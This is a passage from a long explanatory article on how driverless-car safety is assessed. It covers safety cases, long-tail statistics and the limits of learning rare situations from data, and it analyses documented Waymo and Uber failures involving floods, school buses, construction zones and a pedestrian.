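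Severe crashes need a separate check for a similar reason. Scanlon and colleagues found that collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, single-vehicle crashes, and collisions with oncoming traffic make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. A car could therefore lower its overall crash rate by getting much better at avoiding gentle rear-end collisions, without becoming any less likely to kill someone.

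### Deciding on a release

Developers combine the results of these tests in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe in its operational design domain, and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test.

A safety case might claim that a car will not hit people who step into the road at night. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop. The safety case must therefore show that the sensors detect people from at least that distance, including people in dark clothes, and that the planning software brakes for them. It must also cover wet roads, where braking takes longer, and a sensor that fails during a trip.

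The overall target determines how reliable each part must be:

crashes per mile = hazards per mile × share the car handles wrongly × share of those that end in a crash

If someone steps out in front of the car every 100 miles and half of the people it overlooks get out of the way, the car must overlook no more than one person in 50,000 to keep collisions below one per 10 million miles. Popov and colleagues use the same idea in a model where hazards appear at random, the perception system overlooks some and detects others late, and some of the overlooked ones resolve on their own. They estimate how often hazards arise and how long they last from recordings of human driving. A developer can then work out how well the perception system must perform without first driving the car far enough to measure its crash rate.

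UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal author, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes are meant to stop a team from leaving out an awkward subject. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold once the cars are in service. For example, if the case assumes that someone steps out every 100 miles and it actually happens every 20, the permitted share of errors has to fall by a factor of five.

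UL 4600 requires the developer to choose a target and defend it, and sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. The standard can therefore be used for a slow campus shuttle as well as a motorway lorry, but two companies can follow it and accept quite different risks.

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a developer makes the final decision to release a driverless system. It relies on its safety case to judge whether the system is ready and describes its crash statistics as a check after the fact. Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company explained the method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) and the release criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The aim is to leave no unreasonable risk, so some risk may remain.

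Waymo first sorts hazards by whether they come from the car's hardware and software design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. Engineers then test each new software release against criteria for the different kinds of hazard. For design, they examine what happens when components fail or an attacker tries to interfere with the system. For behaviour, they put the software into simulated conflicts, such as another car cutting across its path, and compare its response with a model of a human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Waymo can use that model to calculate something close to the British standard.

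Another criterion is the overall crash rate. Waymo simulates large amounts of ordinary service with the new software, estimates how often it would crash at each level of severity, and compares the results with human benchmarks. Waymo also has criteria for traffic rules, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that get stuck and block the road. A release with a lower predicted crash rate could therefore still raise concern if it drives worse around cyclists.

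The teams responsible take the results to a review, where senior staff can approve the release, send it back or limit where it may drive. After approval, Waymo monitors the fleet for problems the tests missed and considers them in the next review. The company has published its criteria but few of the numerical limits, so outsiders can assess the reasoning but can't confirm that a given release passed.

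Some of the remaining risk comes from situations that nobody thought to include in the safety case. Koopman accepts that developers will never catch all of them, and asks whether they can catch enough for people to tolerate the rest. That depends partly on how often new kinds of situation appear.

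## Why new rare situations keep appearing

Suppose a situation occurs once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a year will meet it about once a decade, while one that drives 4 million miles a week will meet it about every two and a half weeks, even if the roads are the same and the cars drive equally well. The larger fleet covers as many miles in a year as the smaller one would in about two centuries.

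As a fleet grows, it also starts to encounter rarer situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation that each occur once in 10 billion miles. The small fleet would encounter one of them a year, and its operator could dismiss it as a freak event. The large fleet would encounter about four a week, and almost every one would be of a kind new to that fleet.

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company reports that they handle one-in-a-million events every week. It also says that nobody could find every edge case by driving. Koopman expects more cars in more cities to run into more edge cases. Because the number of miles is growing, the number of strange incidents can rise even if the cars aren't getting worse.

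### Estimating what nobody has seen

Zipf's law, named after a linguist who studied how often words occur, is a simple way to describe a long tail. Rank the kinds of situation from the most common to the rarest. The law then gives the share of all situations that belong to the kind at rank *i*:

share of kind i = C ÷ i^β

The constant *C* makes the shares add up to 1. The exponent β, which must be greater than 1, sets how quickly the kinds get rarer. If β is 1.5, the tenth kind is 32 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is 1,000 times rarer. A smaller β means a heavier tail, with more of the total in rare kinds.

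After a fleet has met *T* situations, it has probably seen most kinds whose share is above 1/*T*, which means those up to a rank of roughly T^(1/β). All the kinds beyond rank *i* have a combined share that shrinks as i^(1−β). Putting the two together gives the chance that the next situation is of a kind the fleet has never met:

unseen share ∝ T^(−(β−1)/β)

| β | Unseen share after 1 million situations | Unseen share after 100 million | Data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold |
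|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.007% | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.94% | 0.20% | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 6.8% | 2.7% | 100,000 times as much |

The unseen share always falls as a fleet drives more, but with a heavy tail it falls very slowly. At a β of 1.5, a fleet that multiplies both its total experience and its weekly mileage by 100 is 4.6 times less likely to meet something new in any given mile. Because it drives 100 times as many miles a week, it still meets about 22 times as many new kinds of situation in that time.

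The same exponent appears in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), where it closely matches simulated learning curves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds that the error of neural networks that sort examples into classes also eventually falls at this rate when the features in the data obey Zipf's law. However, Zipf's law made no difference to the long-run rate for networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, so a heavy tail doesn't slow every kind of learning in the same way.

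Developers don't know β, but they can estimate the unseen share without it. The method dates from the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next situation is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ situations seen

The estimate works because a situation picked at random from the log would be new to the rest only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. If a log of 100,000 situations contains 3,000 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 3%.

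*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that the estimate is dependable for power laws such as Zipf's but can fail when the tail is light. This weakness is tolerable for driving, where heavy tails are the worrying case. A more serious weakness is that the estimate assumes the next situation comes from the same mix as the log. A log from Phoenix may be of little use for predicting the first snowy week in another city.

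A car may also need more than one example of a kind of situation to learn to handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, which is closer to Koopman's definition of an edge case. If a car needed ten examples of each kind and β were 1.5, then after a million situations it would be unready for 2.2% of new ones, compared with 0.94% if one example were enough.

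Koopman recommends a practical measure related to these estimates in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). Software engineers have long used the rate at which testers find bugs to judge how many remain. A developer can likewise track how often test cars meet something that the system's requirements and training did not anticipate. Engineers have to examine each incident, because an ordinary programming error doesn't count as a surprise. They also have to examine odd events that did no harm, or the rate will seem lower than it is.

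All of these methods depend on what counts as a kind of situation. If engineers list a mattress, a ladder and a sofa on the road as three kinds, they will find many more new kinds than if they group all three as "large object in lane". The finer list suits a car that has to learn each object separately, while the coarser one suits a car that brakes for anything solid.

### The heavy-tail ceiling

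Fixing failures one at a time works well only if the same failures come back. Koopman (2018) illustrated this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and the developer runs a billion miles of tests.

In the first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Each kind comes up about ten times in the tests, so with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second case there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The tests produce about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, so the engineers see only about 1% of the kinds. Even if every fix works, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. To halve the rate of surprises, the developer would need about 69 billion test miles, which would take more than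 300 years at 4 million miles a week.

The two cars start with the same failure rate, but a developer can tell which case it faces by checking how often surprises repeat. After a billion miles, the first developer has seen almost every surprise several times. About 99% of the second developer's surprises have occurred only once, so the Good-Turing estimate gives a 99% chance that the next surprise will be new.

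Koopman called this limit the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that test driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it acceptably safe, and that the car would also have to detect when it had met something unfamiliar. His argument depends on the tail being heavy, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

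There is some evidence that driving has heavy tails. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, used recordings from the United States, Europe and China to compare vehicles' acceleration with a model's predictions, and counted the deviations of more than five standard deviations. A bell curve underestimated how often these occurred by a factor of about 71,000 on average, while a power law came close to the observed frequency. The study measured how sharply vehicles depart from their predicted motion, so it doesn't give a β for kinds of situation.

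### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the trouble comes from dangerous events being rare in a space with a vast number of variables, whether or not the distribution has a long tail.

Driving scenes differ in many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and what a pedestrian is doing. Conditions that are common individually can be rare in combination. Suppose a car misjudges a scene only when six independent conditions occur together. If each condition holds in a tenth of scenes, all six occur together in one scene in a million. Ten variables with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations, far too many to collect examples of each.

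Misreading an object in one camera frame usually does no harm, because the next frame corrects it. Misreading it in several frames in a row can cause a crash, but this is much rarer than a single error, so the data contain even fewer examples of it.

Liu and Feng also give a mathematical reason why rare events are hard to learn from. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, a computer uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. If only one example in a million is relevant, nearly all of the batch adds random variation and no information. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain conditions, if one example in *n* is relevant, the variance of the estimate is at least *n* times what it would be if the calculation used only the relevant examples. For one in a million,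 the variance is at least a million times as large.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. That is reasonable for the task Liu and Feng had worked on, training simulated vehicles to provoke dangerous situations. It is less convincing for learning to drive, because a car trained on a million normal pedestrian crossings has learned a good deal that helps it handle a pedestrian who stumbles. Liu and Feng note that the condition need not hold exactly, but the curse weakens as cars learn more about rare events from ordinary driving.

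As a driverless car gets safer, it has fewer failures to learn from, so further improvement gets harder. Liu and Feng write that in safety-critical perception, common examples outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one in many cases, while the usual methods for rebalancing data can handle less than a thousand to one.

Each event's rarity does make it hard to learn, but the shape of the tail also affects how long the work takes. In both of Koopman's cases the surprises are all very rare, yet only one of the two developers can finish the work.

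### The Mobileye derivation

The counting model assumes that a system learns each kind of situation soon after seeing it. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that learning can be much slower. It analyses a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters slightly after each example to make the recorded answer more likely.

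In the model, 90% of the examples belong to one common type with two equally correct answers. For each one, the training data record only one of the two answers, chosen at random, much as a recording of a driver passing an obstacle on the left doesn't show that passing on the right was also safe. The other 10% belong to rare types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each rare type has a single correct answer.

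Take a rare type that makes up a share *p* of the examples. After *T* examples it has appeared about *pT* times, and each appearance moves the relevant parameter the same way. The signal is therefore *pT*. Meanwhile the common examples keep moving that parameter back and forth at random. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of *T*. They are also spread over the *d* dimensions of the input, which reduces their effect on any one direction by the square root of *d*. This gives:

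signal ÷ noise = pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the rare type only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires:

T ≥ 1 ÷ (d × p²)

A type that is ten times rarer needs 100 times as much data. With 1,000 dimensions, the network needs about a billion examples to learn a type that appears once in a million, although a million examples would contain it once on average.

The last step adds up the types that the network has not yet learned. Under Zipf's law, their combined share, which is the error, falls as:

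error ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

This exponent is half that of the counting model, so each figure in the last column of the table above has to be squared. At a β of 2, cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. At a β of 1.25, the exponent is 0.1, and the same cut takes 10 billion times as much. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calculates that, at that exponent, reducing the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million would require 10^40 times as much data and 10^40 times as many parameters.

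### How far the derivation reaches

The algebra is correct for the model, but the model is much simpler than a driving system. It has a single hidden layer, and the correct answers for the rare types can be chosen at random, so the network has to learn each type separately. On real roads, a car should slow down and stop for a fallen tree, a flood or an overturned lorry, so learning to handle one could help with the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse.

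The noise comes from common situations with two equally good answers. Some driving is like that, but much of it isn't. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that lane keeping made up 91.8% of the examples in the NVIDIA data used to train its driving network. Drivers still vary in their exact speed and position, so some noise remains, but it should be smaller than the noise from choosing at random between two different answers.

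The derivation also assumes plain SGD, while developers of large networks often use Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that SGD made slow progress on rare classes and that Adam largely avoided the problem. Giving rare classes more weight also helped SGD. These results weaken the case for a universal limit, but they don't refute the derivation, because taking larger steps in a rarely used parameter may also increase its noise.

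Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support the 0.1 exponent by citing the Chinchilla law, a formula for how language models improve with size and data. They put its exponents below 0.1, but the original fit has a data exponent of about 0.28, which describes how fast prediction error falls toward a floor that more data can't lower. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in that fit, but the published law still doesn't support the 0.1 exponent that Mobileye needs.

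An exponent for training loss, the average error that training tries to reduce, is also not an exponent for crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a related point with the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. If a car fails every time it meets this situation, the average loss barely changes because the situation is so rare, but the failure could kill someone. A low average loss therefore doesn't prove that a car is safe. The 10^40 figure also isn't an estimate of the data needed to make a car safe, because a developer could fix the motorcyclist failure without changing the average loss much.

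Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument, which it uses to promote Meteor, its software agent for finding kinds of failure. The company accepts that adding data and computing power is necessary, but objects to relying on more of the same data.

### What improved in Waymo's study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo tested whether driving models improve with scale. It trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using data from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received the road layout, the traffic lights and the past five seconds of road users' movements, and had to predict how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

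The training loss fell roughly as a power of the computing used, as it does for language models. To make the best use of a growing computing budget, the model's size had to grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data set. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because so much driving is in a straight line, so the data contain relatively few examples of less common manoeuvres.

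They also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model's decisions move a simulated car and affect what happens next. An open-loop test only compares predictions with a recording, so small errors can't build up. Each closed-loop run lasted 30 seconds and included recorded traffic and simulated road users that could react to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as the computing used in training rose, in a trend similar to that of the training loss.

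Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents this as the first sign that more data and computing can improve real-world driving. The result is encouraging, but it came from simulation, and the failure count includes both overly timid driving and collisions. The result doesn't show how much collisions fell, or whether driving improved as much in the rarest situations as in the rest. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their computing budgets covered too small a range to establish a power law for the closed-loop results. Their curves also fit better with a floor added, and they don't know whether the floor is a real limit or a product of their data and inputs.

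The data set was also too small to contain many very rare events. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles has a 57% chance of not appearing in 5.6 million miles. A car can gain some extra experience by watching other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that it learns as much from ten miles driven by others within its view as from two or three miles of its own driving.

NVIDIA's results were less promising. Naumann and colleagues trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving to predict the car's path over the next three seconds from camera images. The exponents were about 0.4, four times the Mobileye figure, but the error was approaching a floor. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the path from 93.6 to 91.2 cm. They estimated that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours. A larger network reached the same error with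 about 3,000 hours of data.

In closed-loop simulation, the distance NVIDIA's car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about 1 km. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that carried the car into positions missing from the human recordings, from which it had never learned to recover. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little link between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models of different designs, but that doesn't explain NVIDIA's result, which came from adding data to the same designs. A likelier reason for NVIDIA's result is that its networks had to interpret simulated camera images, while Waymo's models received the positions of objects directly. NVIDIA also tested only two motorway scenarios with little traffic.

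Later work confirms that training loss can be predictable. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model that generates driving video came within 3.6% of the loss its developers had forecast from much smaller models. Repeating the same recordings reduced the average loss about as well as adding new ones, but repetition can't show the model kinds of events that the recordings don't contain.

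### What the two camps disagree about

Waymo and Mobileye both believe that collecting ordinary driving data is not enough to make a car safe. Waymo also uses simulation to create rare events, and a separate system in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Mobileye trains on millions of hours of driving. Both companies also have reason to seek out rare examples, because *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

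The main disagreement is about how much a system learns about rare situations from common ones. In the Mobileye model it learns nothing, so it needs examples of every rare type. Supporters of scaling expect it to learn a great deal. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) asserts that systems trained on millions of hours respond appropriately to unusual pedestrians, construction zones and emergency vehicles without anyone programming them to. If that is right, the number of rare types a system must learn separately is much smaller than a list of odd events suggests.

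Researchers could settle this by removing whole kinds of situation from the training data and measuring how often models of increasing size fail on them. If failures fell nearly as fast with model size as they do for familiar situations, the counting argument would greatly overstate the work left. If failures hardly fell, the developer would have to find or create those situations. Researchers can't use Waymo's closed-loop score for this because it combines failures from many kinds of scenario.

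### Why people cope with novelty

Human drivers are the best evidence that a driver need not see every kind of situation in advance. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, which at 30 mph is less than 3,000 miles. Under the counting model, such a driver would be unprepared for almost every rare situation. Yet US drivers travel about 84 million miles per road death.

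People can handle driving situations they haven't met before partly because they bring knowledge from outside driving. A learner already knows that a ball may have a child running after it and that a mattress on a roof rack can blow off. It also helps that many different surprises call for the same response. A driver who can't identify an object ahead can still slow down and leave more room.

Koopman describes driving toward a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing because something seemed wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see, and he would have caught the leash if he had driven between them. He didn't need to have seen that situation before, because noticing that it was odd gave him time to work it out.

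People are more likely to miss a familiar hazard when it seldom appears. Psychologists have found that drivers watching road videos miss more hazards when hazards are rare, and Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that this applies even to very dangerous ones. A computer can keep checking for a hazard however rarely it appears, so a driverless car could handle familiar rare events better than people do, but unfamiliar ones worse.

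Developers are trying to give cars some of the same general knowledge. Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes far outside its usual driving data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The model is too slow to control the car directly, so it supplies hints to a faster system. This approach can reduce the number of situations the car has to learn one by one. But the car still has to detect when a scene is unfamiliar, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in those cases.

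## Sorting documented failures by the kind of rarity

A car that detects something odd may still respond badly. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected water across the road, slowed down and drove into it. In several other well-documented failures, the sensors also detected the danger in time. Engineers who know only that a situation was rare can't tell whether to collect more examples of it, change how the car uses what it already detects, or improve how it checks itself. Sorting the failures by what was rare about them makes that choice easier.

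| What was rare | Documented cases | What the failures mainly call for |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions | Flooded road, 2026 | Stopping when the car can't judge the danger |
| The arrangement of ordinary things | Pedestrian with a bicycle, 2018; towed pickup, 2023 | Better use of context |
| Examples in training or testing, although people know the situation well | School buses, 2025; closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, 2026 | More data and clearer priorities between rules |
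| The aftermath of a crash | Pedestrian dragged by a car, 2023 | Better self-monitoring |
| A disruption that affects many cars at once | City-wide power cut, 2025 | A plan for the whole fleet |

This is a working classification, and some cases fit more than one row. The rare feature of a scene did not always cause the failure.

Much of the evidence comes from recalls, in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and sets out a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update. The explanations in these filings are the companies' own. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently, but it has examined fewer cases.

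### A flooded road

The San Antonio car was on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed but kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. According to Traffic Technology Today, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on April 4.

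The car perceived the hazard, so the fault was in its decision. Slowing down is the right response to most water on a road because most of it is shallow, but a car that can't tell how deep the water is has to stop. According to Waymo's filing, the defect was that its cars slowed but did not stop on faster roads. More recordings of wet roads would probably not have fixed this, since few of them show what happens to a car in deep water.

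Waymo recalled 3,791 cars with systems produced since March 2022, so the gap may have existed for four years before a flood exposed it.

Waymo's first fix did not keep its cars out of floodwater. On the day of the accident, the company restricted service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. On May 20, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reported that an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road there and got stuck. The Next Web adds that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning, and restrictions that depend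 on warnings can't protect a car from flooding that starts before them.

### Ordinary things in an unusual arrangement

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before impact.

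The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 mph, so it was then about 110 metres away from her. If it had reacted within half a second and braked at 5 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in about 49 metres.

Instead, the software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then waited a second before responding because Uber had built in a delay to prevent braking for false alarms.

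People and bicycles are common, and people often cross wherever it suits them. More pictures of people with bicycles would probably have improved the car's labels, but it had enough reason to slow down without the right label, because it had tracked something solid moving towards its lane for several seconds.

Uber removed the delay and changed the software to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data from the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the engineers already knew what the car would encounter. Uber later sold its self-driving unit without ever launching a driverless service, so the changes never had to work without a safety driver.

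The 2023 case did much less damage. That December, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo with nobody in it hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. When Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024, it said the software had predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the direction it faced did not match the direction it was moving.

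Here too, the cars had detected the pickup. Vehicles nearly always travel the way they point, so their orientation is a good clue to where they will go next. But the pickup's movement contradicted that clue for as long as the cars could see it, and the software should have given the movement more weight. As in Tempe, the software relied on an assumption about a type of object when it had direct evidence of what this one was doing.

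Waymo updated its cars between December 2023 and January 2024, and its 2025 and 2026 recall filings on school buses, floods and construction zones describe no similar collision. The update may well have worked, but pickups towed at that angle are so rare that the cars might not have encountered another.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of the incident from the news media and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million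 miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had likely occurred.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour to an interaction between two features. Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. That feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path.

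The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to obey the law before a rule meant for a different situation overrode the rule for school buses. Too little testing explains this failure better than a shortage of school buses in the training data, since the new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September without anyone noticing that the two rules conflicted.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a bus. The company recalled 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 citations for passing buses and no collisions.

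The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer list. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, the head of NHTSA's defects office refers to 19 documented cases and asks whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025). In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district concluded that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

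The district also tried to help train the cars by bringing buses to a parking lot where Waymo could record their lights and stop arms. This kind of session can provide many clear examples of the signals from different angles, but it can't easily reproduce the traffic, glare and awkward junctions of a school run. It also would not reveal a conflict between two driving rules unless the engineers staged one.

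Violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from January 12, 2026, on an Austin street with two lanes in each direction and a center turning lane. An empty Waymo facing the school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person there wrongly answered no, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

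That looks like a different fault from the one Waymo had repaired. The software was uncertain whether the signals were on, in clear daylight, and had not classified the car as being in the bus's way. More recordings of lights and stop arms could reduce that uncertainty. One kind of violation can therefore have several causes, and repairing one leaves the others in place.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, four while the Waymo was waiting and one following it. Their behaviour complicates training, though it doesn't excuse the Waymo's. A system that learns by imitating recorded drivers could learn to do the same unless somebody removes or corrects such examples.

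On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which also mentions six violations recorded by schools in Atlanta. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

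The fix could have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it, because the cars drove much further in that period. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at 2 million a week. Suppose the fleet then drove 120 million miles, averaging 3 million a week over 40 weeks of school. If the fix had cut violations per mile by 80%, about 57% of violations would still have come after it.

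Even so, the repair was incomplete. Waymo described and corrected a specific behaviour, but the school district and NHTSA wanted the cars to stop passing buses, whatever the cause.

### Closed freeway lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, as saying that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

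NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception and more examples would help a car that misses a sign, but if it sees the cones and drives between them to avoid another hazard, it needs to get better at judging which danger is worse.

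A simulation study suggests that better perception would not be enough. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of US roadworks into 2,201 simulated scenes from 17 cities. The researchers tested planners, the software that chooses a car's path, and gave them the correct position of every object. The original human driving scored above 90 out of 100 in every scene, because the researchers kept only scenes that met that standard. The best purely learned planner averaged 33, one using hand-written rules averaged 53, and a hybrid of the two averaged 58.

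Many of the planners failed to make the lane changes that the roadworks required. The hybrid left the permitted area in 18% of scenes when the scoring allowed only the lanes on the human driver's route, but in only 1% when every lane on the map counted as open. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some planners rely heavily on the centre lines of mapped lanes, which help in normal driving but are the wrong path to follow when cones mark a different one. These were research planners trained on ordinary driving, so their scores don't measure how well Waymo's software would do. But they made a similar mistake to the Bay Area cars, even though they were given the exact position of everything around them.

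Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. The recall update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the update by June 29.

The repair did not stop the incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The number of freeway miles driven in each period isn't public, so the rate per mile may have fallen. None of the autumn incidents involved a collision or injury, but they mainly endangered construction workers, who have little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November,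 and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. The second recall covers 4,488 cars, and Waymo is still working on the remedy.

### Police instructions

Around the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock on a California freeway. In this manoeuvre, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

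In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls being confused by a rolling roadblock after moving to California. He stayed behind the police car anyway, because an officer swerving around with lights flashing obviously did not want to be passed. He argues that driving depends on social behaviour as well as rules, and that drivers constantly work out what other people want from them. This kind of general knowledge lets people handle unfamiliar situations, and a driverless car would have difficulty learning it from examples of roadblocks alone.

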